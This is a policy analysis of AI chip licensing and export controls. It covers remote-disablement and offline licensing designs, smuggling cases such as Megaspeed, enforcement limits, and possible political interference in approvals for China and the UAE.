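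The dispute over whether location software can work is a reason for caution about industry statements on feasibility, though such software does not switch chips off. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

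Petrie and colleagues expected American export rules, including the security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule, to create some of the demand for secure chips. With that rule gone, manufacturers have one less reason to develop such chips.

### A switch in essential services

Hospitals, banks and electricity companies could come to depend on AI models, and a licensing failure could then interrupt their work. Suppose every chip runs on a 6.8-day licence, renewal dates are evenly spread, and nobody has a spare licence. If the regulator's signing system failed for three days, about 44% of the chips would stop before it recovered. One spare licence per chip would prevent this, but it would also let owners keep using their chips for about an extra week after the regulator refused to renew their licences.

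Losing the signing keys would be worse. Petrie warns that destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips, so he recommends keeping backups in several places. In case connections fail, he suggests licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or by hand. These precautions are sensible, but the regulator would have to maintain them for as long as anyone depended on the chips.

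The risk is much smaller if only large training runs need a licence. A laboratory can usually resume an interrupted run from its last saved copy, whereas a hospital may need an answer immediately. With the fallback to 1% performance, a service that normally needs 1,000 chips would have the power of ten, which is too little to serve its users. A protected baseline for approved models would be better, if engineers can make it secure.

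A foreign government might reject even a perfectly reliable switch, because if the United States alone signed the licences, it could shut down that country's data centres in a trade dispute. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically "speculative" for this reason. Requiring several governments to sign would weaken American control but let a few of them block renewals for everyone. Accepting a licence from any one of several governments would prevent such blocking but make it easier for a friendly government to protect a violator.

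### Security holes and lost sales

In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia rejected kill switches, arguing that they create "single points of failure". It compared them to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*.

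The criticism applies best to a chip that stops on a remote command, which an intruder might learn to send. Offline licensing doesn't need such a command, because the chip stops if it doesn't receive permission. Someone who stole the signing key could allow forbidden work but could not use the key to order a chip to stop. Requiring two or more regulators to sign each licence, as Petrie suggests, would also make a single stolen key less useful.

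Nvidia is still right that the signing system would be an attractive target and that any extra security code can contain mistakes. Some chips could run a faulty firmware version indefinitely if their owners never installed the correction. Petrie recommends independent testing and rewards for people who report flaws. Petrie and colleagues want their device's whole design open to inspection, partly so that foreign buyers could check it for hidden functions.

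Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over concerns that H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone such control. If the law required an off-switch, Nvidia could no longer make that denial, and foreign companies would have a reason to buy from a manufacturer outside the system.

Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres is already near zero, according to The Standard, so it has little to lose there. The greater commercial risk is in countries that can still buy its best chips freely. Buyers who face a ban may prefer a chip that needs a licence to no chip at all, and Petrie argues that manufacturers might accept the system if it let them sell to these buyers. O'Gara and colleagues think it could at least make governments less likely to extend export controls to more countries, but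 they doubt that governments would roll back existing controls without extremely high confidence in the technology.

### Chips without a lock

A firmware update could bring some existing chips into the system, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of favourable treatment for future export licences, or of the manufacturer's warranty. Those incentives would work on a cloud company that buys chips every year, but would do little to persuade a smuggler, who has no warranty to protect and doesn't apply for licences.

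Hardware locks would apply only to new chips. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide about 6% of it after four years. That would help a government that mainly wants to control the most powerful clusters. But the old chips that still worked would be as fast as before, so Scher and colleagues' concern about the absolute number of unmonitored chips would remain.

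The 6% figure also depends on every manufacturer taking part. Chinese companies already produce AI chips for their home market, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any country able to make its own chips could gradually leave an international system by making chips without the device. Until unlocked chips became scarce, a company whose licence had lapsed could try to buy or rent them.

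## How chips reach unapproved users

A company that doesn't qualify for a licence can lie in its application, buy through a front company, or find an approved owner who will pass chips on after delivery. It may also have a foreign subsidiary that a refusal doesn't cover. Some chips are outside any American licensing system because their owners bought them before the rules began or because a Chinese company made them.

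### What fictitious companies obtained

No government seems to have published an undercover test of chip licensing. The closest evidence comes from tests of licensing for radioactive materials, which hospitals use in treatment machines and builders use in moisture gauges, but which terrorists could put in a "dirty bomb". American buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its role. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly used fictitious companies to try to buy these materials.

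Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, describe how investigators obtained a licence from the NRC for a company that existed only on paper. They drew almost all the information in the application from the NRC's own website. After nine days, an examiner phoned to ask for corrections, including a promise to return the machines to the company's office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise. Getting the licence took about four weeks. They then altered it to remove its limit on quantity and sent it to two suppliers. Both agreed to ship, and one offered twice as many machines as the investigators had requested, with a volume discount. The investigators also applied to a state regulator, but did not succeed because the examiner there said she would visit the premises.

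The NRC later told its own offices and the states to visit unknown applicants. In the next test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators rented vacant space for three fictitious companies and left it empty. Officials who visited rejected two of the applications. In the third case, the official accepted the investigators' assurances, and the company got its licence. By combining orders from several suppliers, the company secured commitments for enough radioactive material to reach a more dangerous category, which requires stricter checks.

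In a later test, the investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, they set up five shell companies with websites and copied licences from images on the internet. Two American suppliers shipped the material, which the investigators refused on delivery. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) adds that a foreign supplier exposed the forgery by contacting the state regulator, although no US rule required it to check and it lost a sale by doing so.

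Since 2019, regulators have had to visit every unknown applicant in person. But sellers of smaller, still dangerous quantities of radioactive material don't have to confirm a buyer's licence with the agency that issued it. The commissioners split 2–2 on a rule to require this, and GAO had recorded no further action by March 2026. The NRC expects to finish work on anti-forgery features, such as QR codes, in early 2027, almost twenty years after the first altered licence.

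These tests support two parts of the domestic certificate for chip buyers, the site visit before approval and the register that every seller must consult. They also show why an exemption for small orders needs a running total of each buyer's purchases. Money would be a bigger obstacle for a fictitious chip buyer, since 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. An unknown company with that much to spend ought to attract attention.

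### Subsidiaries of refused companies

BIS puts companies it distrusts on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send them US goods, and BIS usually refuses it. A listing has traditionally covered only the named company, so a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying.

BIS added the Chinese server maker Inspur to the list in March 2023. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, which relays a Financial Times investigation, reports that a partly owned subsidiary in California was not listed, renamed itself Aivres, and kept buying from Nvidia, which had concluded that Aivres met the rules. Two years later, BIS listed six other Inspur subsidiaries, including some that had helped the parent evade the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Nvidia says it has since restricted sales to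 Aivres.

In September 2025 BIS extended every listing to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, it suspended that rule for one year. It is unclear whether the rule has applied since that one-year period ended.

Since October 2023, AI chips have been under a stricter licence requirement that also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. The requirement predates the guidance BIS issued on these subsidiaries in May 2026. A Chinese parent can get around the requirement by selling a foreign unit to a friendly buyer, which leaves the unit with no Chinese parent on paper.

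### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was once Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. It began as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and took its present name after a change of owner in 2023. According to NDTV, a server maker that wanted to buy Nvidia systems in bulk had to show that its final customer had three years of corporate records and was not majority-owned by Chinese nationals. Anyone who buys an existing company also gets its records, so the records are weak evidence of what the company does now.

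The reported sums measure different things. The earliest, from a New York Times article in October 2025, was nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company (reposted by World Trade Scanner as *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*). Bloomberg, cited by Thairath Online, used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to count about 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, more than half of them Blackwells. The Financial Times also reported $4.6 billion, but for imports by one Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, from one American server maker between December 2024 and December 2025. The two $4.6 billion totals must overlap, so adding them would count some shipments twice.

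The largest figure reported for Megaspeed is $13.3 billion, from internal records that Reuters reviewed. It combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it is not the value of chips bought. Bloomberg's count of 136,000 chips is the most useful figure for judging scale. If every chip were only as fast as an H100, together they would provide about 2.2 billion TPP, or 180 times the November rule's threshold.

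Commerce opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after officials watching for diverted chips noticed suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Tom's Hardware writes that BIS inspectors reportedly visited a Malaysian site late that year and found that servers that should have been running were still in their crates. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. BIS added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after departments quarreled publicly over the delay.

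Hardware kept arriving in the seventeen months between Nvidia's decision and the government's. The New York Times found from shipping records that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached the Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued.

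Chips may reach unapproved users partly because Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and other partners, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it refuses a server maker's sale if the maker names Megaspeed as the customer. That check fails if the maker names another customer, and it may not cover chips the maker already has in stock. Nvidia did not disclose the block until November 2026, so other sellers had no public warning before then. A licensing agency could warn sellers by publishing its refusals.

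No one has proven that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The company says it operates lawfully and complies with US export rules, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but no prosecutor appears to have charged the company. Hindustan Times' *Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at US request* (2026) notes that no public finding has established a violation.

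Some evidence does suggest diversion. Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026, at the FBI's request, and found unused server racks but no GPUs. An unnamed official told The Straits Times that investigators believed much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone on to China. Bloomberg traced Blackwell systems to Shanghai data centres linked to Megaspeed's founder, partly by looking up a serial number in a public warranty database. But Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed sent them there, and it is unknown whether the US government had authorised the shipment.

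Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country, but his government may have little information to base this on. Companies can bring AI chips into Malaysia without a permit, and only since July 2025 have they needed a permit to send them out, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

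It is also possible that no chips were smuggled. The internal records show Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, ordering 440 Blackwell systems for $1.52 billion under an agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad. At about $3.45 million each, the systems were probably racks of 72 chips, or nearly 32,000 chips in total. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* notes that the records do not identify the final users or show that any hardware went to China. Apex is one of the six affiliates on the Entity List. Alibaba disputes the listing and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US rules.

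The case shows a weakness in buyer vetting wherever the chips ended up. If they went to China, approving the buyer did not keep them in Malaysia. If they stayed in Malaysia, a Chinese company could still rent tens of thousands of chips that it could not have bought, a gap that the November rule was meant to close.

The listing also drew criticism for being too narrow. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that it lacks a special designation extending controls to foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. For those chips, the listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence. The missing designation therefore seems to matter mainly for less powerful products.

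### Prosecutions

Authorities in three places have brought large diversion cases.

| Place and date | Accused | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| United States, March 2026 | Three people with links to the server maker Super Micro | Servers worth $510 million |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | Nine people, including an Nvidia employee | 74 servers with Blackwell chips |
| Singapore, latest charges November 2026 | Five people and six companies | 917 servers in 41 transactions |

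The American and Taiwanese figures come from Korea JoongAng Daily, and the Singaporean ones from Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. All of these figures are allegations. If each server held the usual eight chips, the Singaporean case would involve about 7,300 chips and the Taiwanese one about 590.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up another network, which had falsified shipping papers and relabelled H100s and H200s. The department said the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

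Fortune (2025) mentions a report that Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to check whether customers in South-East Asia still had their servers. A single check may not be enough. Tom's Hardware describes an unproven accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. The possibility of such deception is a good reason for inspectors to return unannounced.

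These investigators could use customs declarations as evidence, which officials enforcing a domestic licensing system would lack. Chips bound for China have to cross a border, and a false declaration is a crime that prosecutors can prove from documents. A dealer in Texas could drive chips to an unlicensed warehouse in Ohio without declaring anything, so officials would depend on the register, electricity records and informants.

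### Estimates of smuggled volume

Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) tried to estimate the whole trade. From incomplete public evidence, they judged that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median deserves little weight on its own.

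The Financial Times used a narrower method, examining dozens of sales contracts and company filings and interviewing people with direct knowledge of the deals. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Nvidia replied that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The contracts are better evidence than a general impression of the market, but they don't prove that the chips were delivered.

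Sellers asked about $489,000, some 50% above the American price, for a rack the size of a large suitcase. Each rack holds eight chips, so $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000. At that rate, the total for a full year would be about 65,000, which is within Grunewald and Fist's range but well below their median. Smaller servers can also hold powerful chips. Nvidia's chief executive has argued that AI servers are too heavy to smuggle in large numbers, since a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, but this is true only of the largest racks.

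The price also gives a rough idea of how many shipments officials would have to seize to make the trade unprofitable. A smuggler who pays the American price of $326,000 and sells for $489,000 breaks even when

(1 − p) × 489,000 = 326,000

where p is the share of racks seized. The answer is one in three, and somewhat less once the smuggler has paid for transport and middlemen. No enforcement agency is likely to catch that many for long. Prison sentences probably deter people more than seizures do, at least where the organisers live within reach of a court.

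### Enforcement capacity

BIS polices American exports of every kind with a staff of several hundred. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth more than twice the 2026 budget. Grunewald and Fist found in 2025 that a single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, the region where most of the Megaspeed hardware arrived.

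Companies do much of the checking themselves, and they also have limited resources. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Korea JoongAng Daily. In December 2026, Nvidia announced it would appoint a chief compliance officer.

More inspectors would help, but the Megaspeed case suggests that acting quickly matters as much. BIS had suspicions in 2024 and reportedly saw crated servers that year. A licensing law could let officials freeze further deliveries for, say, 60 days while they investigate, and give the buyer a quick appeal. This would give the agency an option between permanent blacklisting and doing nothing.

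### Old chips and Chinese chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chip sales, estimated in January 2026 that companies had already sold AI chips with the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. The owners could resell or rent those chips to anyone unless a licensing law also required them to register the chips and restricted transfers.

Chinese manufacturers supply another part of the market. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and output has probably grown since. Chinese chips still lag behind Nvidia's in software, according to Tom's Hardware, and even Chinese companies that publicly promote them often rely on Nvidia hardware to train large models. A US export licence does not cover a chip that uses no American technology. A domestic licence could cover such chips inside the country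 that adopted it, if the law defined them by performance rather than by maker.

Huawei got some of its chips because the manufacturer didn't vet its customers well enough. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through other companies. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. Huawei's best AI processor used two, so two million would be enough for a million processors, each with about three-quarters of an H100's total processing performance (TPP). This lapse may have given China more computing power than several years of smuggling, which is why a licensing system has to check who orders chips from the factories as well as who buys the finished product.

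### How much leakage is tolerable

Suppose that one in a thousand of the 15 million H100-equivalents, or 15,000, ended up with unapproved users. A government trying to stay ahead of a rival could tolerate that loss. Even if the rival got all of them, those chips would provide far less computing power than a single data centre with 400,000 Blackwells. The rival would also have paid about 50% extra, waited for irregular deliveries and done without the manufacturer's support. *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that companies on the Entity List struggle to get spare parts and updates even for equipment they already have.

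Leakage on the scale of the higher estimates is more serious, because a developer with 140,000 H100s in one place could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. But smugglers' customers would find it hard to assemble such a cluster, and other governments would probably notice its electricity use. Controls can still cause a useful delay when tens of thousands of chips get through, as long as approved buyers keep buying many more.

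The same 15,000 chips would badly undermine the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. They would make more than 900 groups of 16, and under the assumptions in the treaty's commentary, each group could retrain an existing model past the treaty's ceiling in about ten weeks. The higher price of smuggled chips would do little to prevent this. Sixteen would cost just under $1 million, about $326,000 more than the American price, which a government or a wealthy company could afford. Vetting buyers can't be the main defence when a few hundred chips are enough to do harm.

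As algorithms improve, the tolerable case gradually becomes the dangerous one. If new methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 20,000 chips today would take about 740 in three years. That is slightly fewer than the November rule allows a data centre to rent to restricted customers, and about 150 more than prosecutors say the Taiwanese group tried to move. A licensing agency could lower its thresholds to keep up, but each time it did, it would have to vet more buyers and trace smaller shipments.

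## Political interference in approvals

When an agency lowers its licensing threshold, more buyers need an official's permission, and politicians have more chances to influence who gets it. Officials who approve chip sales have to weigh security against trade and diplomacy, so two honest officials can disagree about the same buyer. Neither a surprising approval nor a plausible security reason is therefore enough to show whether an official acted honestly.

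### Five explanations for a decision

Suppose officials approve the 20,000 chips for Kuala Lumpur after refusing them for two years. They may have changed their policy for a good reason, such as better Malaysian customs checks. They may have traded the approval for money or another concession, or granted it as a favour to an ally or donor. Chip makers may also have gained so much influence that officials now share their view of the risks, which political scientists call regulatory capture. If officials refuse again, they may be punishing the owner for criticising the government.

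| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy change | Officials gave the reason beforehand, and similar buyers get the same treatment | Staff found no change in the risk, or only one company benefits |
| Sale | Approval depends on a payment or promise | The terms reduce a security risk, or approval came before any offer |
| Favour | Similar applicants without connections wait or fail | Unconnected applicants get the same terms |
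| Punishment | A refusal or delay follows criticism, while quieter companies get through | Officials had recorded the problem before the criticism |
| Capture | Decisions follow the industry's requests for years, whoever applies | The agency often imposes rules that the industry opposes |

Several of these can be true at once. A government may have good reason to trust a country and still demand money from it.

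The best evidence of political interference would come from comparing many applications. Suppose officials approve 9 of 10 applicants with political connections, but 15 of 30 similar applicants without them. If connections made no difference, the connected group would do at least this well by chance about 3% of the time. Outsiders can't make this comparison for chip exports because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. They have to judge from individual cases, many known only from press reports.

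### Payment for sales to China

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for that market. In July it agreed to grant them. In August President Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue in return and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down to 15%. AMD, a rival chip maker, accepted the same share for its own chip.

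The H20 approval looks like a sale, since the president himself described the price. He defended it by saying the chip was obsolete, which would be a reason to approve it but not to charge for approval. If the chip was dangerous, a 15% payment did not make it safer. Regulatory capture fits less well, because the April licence requirement had already led Nvidia to write down $4.5 billion.

The arrangement was also legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing a licence application. Nvidia told investors in August that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the deal probably raised little money.

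The government used a different method, a tariff, to collect money from the H200. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a percentage of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*. In January 2026 he put a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and some similar chips, with exemptions for American data centres and several other domestic uses. Chips bound for China incur the tariff because they come from Taiwan and have to pass through an American testing laboratory on the way.

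A published tariff is better than a private bargain because every seller faces the same rate and everyone can see it. It still gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. If officials approved 300,000 H200s with a declared value of $30,000 each, the tariff would raise

0.25 × 300,000 × $30,000 = $2.25 billion

That is nearly ten times BIS's budget for 2026. Each chip refused would cost the Treasury $7,500. BIS doesn't keep the revenue, so its staff gain nothing from an approval, but a president can take credit for the money. An ordinary licensing fee avoids this problem if it covers only the cost of the review and applicants pay it whether or not they get a license.

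### The March 2026 draft

The Commerce Department considered making investment a condition of more approvals. In March 2026 Reuters reported, citing a document it had seen, that officials were debating whether to require the buyer's country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees for orders of 200,000 chips or more. At 2025 prices, 200,000 H100s would cost more than $6 billion. Commerce said it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in its agreements with Middle Eastern governments. It withdrew the draft about a week later, and published accounts of the November rule mention no investment condition.

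Security guarantees can reduce the risk from exported chips, but requiring a buyer to invest in Ohio does not protect its data centre in Johor. The best argument for an investment condition is that it could keep a large share of the world's computing power in the United States, as the AI Diffusion Rule tried to do by limiting how much the most trusted companies could place abroad. To do this, the condition would require each buyer to install a fixed number of chips in America for every chip exported. Promises to invest a dollar amount are easier to inflate, and officials can negotiate them separately with each country.

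### The United Arab Emirates

On 14 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that let the UAE government and approved companies buy AI chips without a licence. To justify the change, the Bureau cites decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own export controls. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also notes the UAE's role in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February.

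*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes a deal made four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company recently started by Trump's family. Tahnoon is the UAE's national-security adviser and controls G42, the main Emirati AI company to benefit from the rule. Trump later disclosed receiving $263 million from the sale of the stake.

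Another Emirati company, the state-backed investor MGX, used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The currency is a stablecoin, so its issuer takes in a dollar for each coin and can earn interest on the dollars until holders redeem their coins. At 4% interest, $2 billion earns $80 million a year. In one sentence of the July rule, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX.

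The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives. He called the change one of the administration's most significant achievements. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told him it smelled like it could be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme", and Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

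Commerce staff had advised against the change a year earlier, according to unnamed sources in a Politico report, which Mail.ru's *Решение Трампа о доступе ОАЭ к передовым технологиям США вызвало серьезную обеспокоенность* summarises. The staff warned that easier rules could help China get American technology, and that G42 used Huawei equipment and poorly protected systems. Kessler and other senior officials reportedly disregarded the warnings, and a former employee said the outcome had seemed settled in advance.

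The war explains the timing better than the business deals do. Hindustan Times reports that the UAE had sought easier access to chips since the Biden administration and, according to unnamed people, got a warmer reception after the fighting began. The World Liberty investment came eighteen months before the rule. It is also normal for a government to reward a military ally with better trade terms.

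But Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, points out in the same article that fighting alongside the United States is little evidence that an ally can secure a data centre. The UAE also received a status that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return.

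The sentence about MGX is the hardest part of the rule to explain as ordinary policy. BIS promised MGX favourable treatment and gave no reason for choosing it. G42 has to become American or reapply, but BIS set no similar condition for MGX. The promise would look less suspicious if BIS had made it to every Emirati investor that met a published standard.

The public record shows a serious conflict of interest, but no evidence that anyone exchanged an investment for an approval. A criminal case would also be hard to bring, because the federal law that bars officials from decisions affecting their own finances doesn't apply to the president. Prosecutors would instead have to prove bribery or another offence, which usually requires evidence of an exchange.

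### Who delayed the Megaspeed listing?

In the Megaspeed case, critics accuse the Commerce Department of failing to restrict a suspicious buyer. The dispute became public after Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive who US intelligence agencies believe is a Chinese spy. China denies the spying allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed. "But Commerce has the pen," he told CNBC, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) adds that Bessent's deputy had been "pushing this for months".

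Commerce and the Justice Department replied on 17 November with a joint statement defending the inquiry. They cited interviews as well as the site check and the request for Nvidia's sales records, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Commerce added Megaspeed to the trade blacklist six days later.

Much of the other information comes from anonymous sources. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) separates their claims from official statements. Former Commerce employees gave their account in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

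| Claim | Who makes it | Reply or supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four agencies backed a listing for months | Bessent, on the record | Commerce and Justice defended their investigation |
| Lutnick and his advisers refused White House requests to act from autumn 2025 | Unnamed sources, to Axios | Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively |
| Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room | Unnamed sources, to Axios | Commerce says on the record, "This is false" |
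| Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had permitted it | An unnamed Commerce official, to the New York Times | Staff declined to meet him; another unnamed person told the Associated Press that Nvidia did not intervene |
| Commerce stopped adding companies to the Entity List | Unnamed former officials, to CBS News | The government's official journal shows no additions for more than a year after 9 October 2025 |

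Unnamed sources told the New York Times that Commerce paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which was running a criminal inquiry. That could have been a good reason to wait, because a listing might have warned the suspects. But Senator Tom Cotton publicly asked for an investigation in October 2025 (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025), so a listing after that would have revealed little. Officials also don't need a conviction to list a company, only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe the company threatens US security or foreign policy.

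Trade policy may explain the freeze better than a favour to one Nvidia customer does, because the freeze covered every company. Axios's sources said Lutnick feared that action against Megaspeed would escalate the trade war with China, as Inquisitr reports. If the account is right, Lutnick made a policy choice without announcing it, and other departments had no public decision to challenge. Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it", but a few days earlier the White House had expressed "complete confidence" in him, in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*.

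Even the policy that Commerce was supposed to enforce was unclear. Bessent complained that Trump wanted China to receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to one published version of his remarks. Another version has "above A100s", an older model. Both limits conflict with Trump's decision to allow sales of the faster H200.

The Entity List rules show why it matters which department controls the process. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by Treasury when appropriate, can add a company by majority vote. The Trade Representative has no vote. With Treasury taking part, the departments that Bessent named would have had three of the five votes. But Commerce chairs the committee, and the 30-day deadline for a vote starts only when the chair circulates a proposal. It isn't publicly known whether Commerce ever circulated one.

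When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the new remote-access rule on 15 November, it took the unusual step of describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The White House is entitled to settle such disagreements, and it is useful to know who wrote a rule. But companies must now apply for licences to an agency that has publicly distanced itself from the rule it must interpret.

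President Trump's part in Huang's return makes regulatory capture harder to dismiss. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, hours before Commerce listed Megaspeed. Trump said he had "convinced" the directors and given them assurances about national security. The listing and the remote-access rule are evidence against simple capture, since both restrict Nvidia's customers. But Trump intervened to help the head of a company whose sales his departments were investigating, which will make future decisions in Nvidia's favour harder to trust.

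### What courts can review

Export-control decisions are not subject to ordinary court review, which comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act. That law lets companies ask a judge to overturn a federal agency's decision for being arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. BIS also used its exemption from public consultation for the July rule on the UAE.

A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their legal powers, though such claims rarely succeed. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington heard a challenge from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. Esquel argued that the law did not permit a listing on human-rights grounds. The court refused to suspend the listing because Esquel had not shown that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

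A company refused a licence can appeal within the Commerce Department. The appeal goes to the under secretary who oversees BIS, currently Kessler, so it offers little protection if the pressure came from him.

Restoring ordinary court review would help companies that officials had wrongly refused, but it would do much less about favouritism. The company that benefits from an improper approval won't sue, and a member of the public would struggle to show the personal injury that American courts require. A competitor might be able to show injury if the approved buyer had taken chips the competitor needed.

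### Domestic AI companies

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use security powers against an American AI developer. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use its product. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

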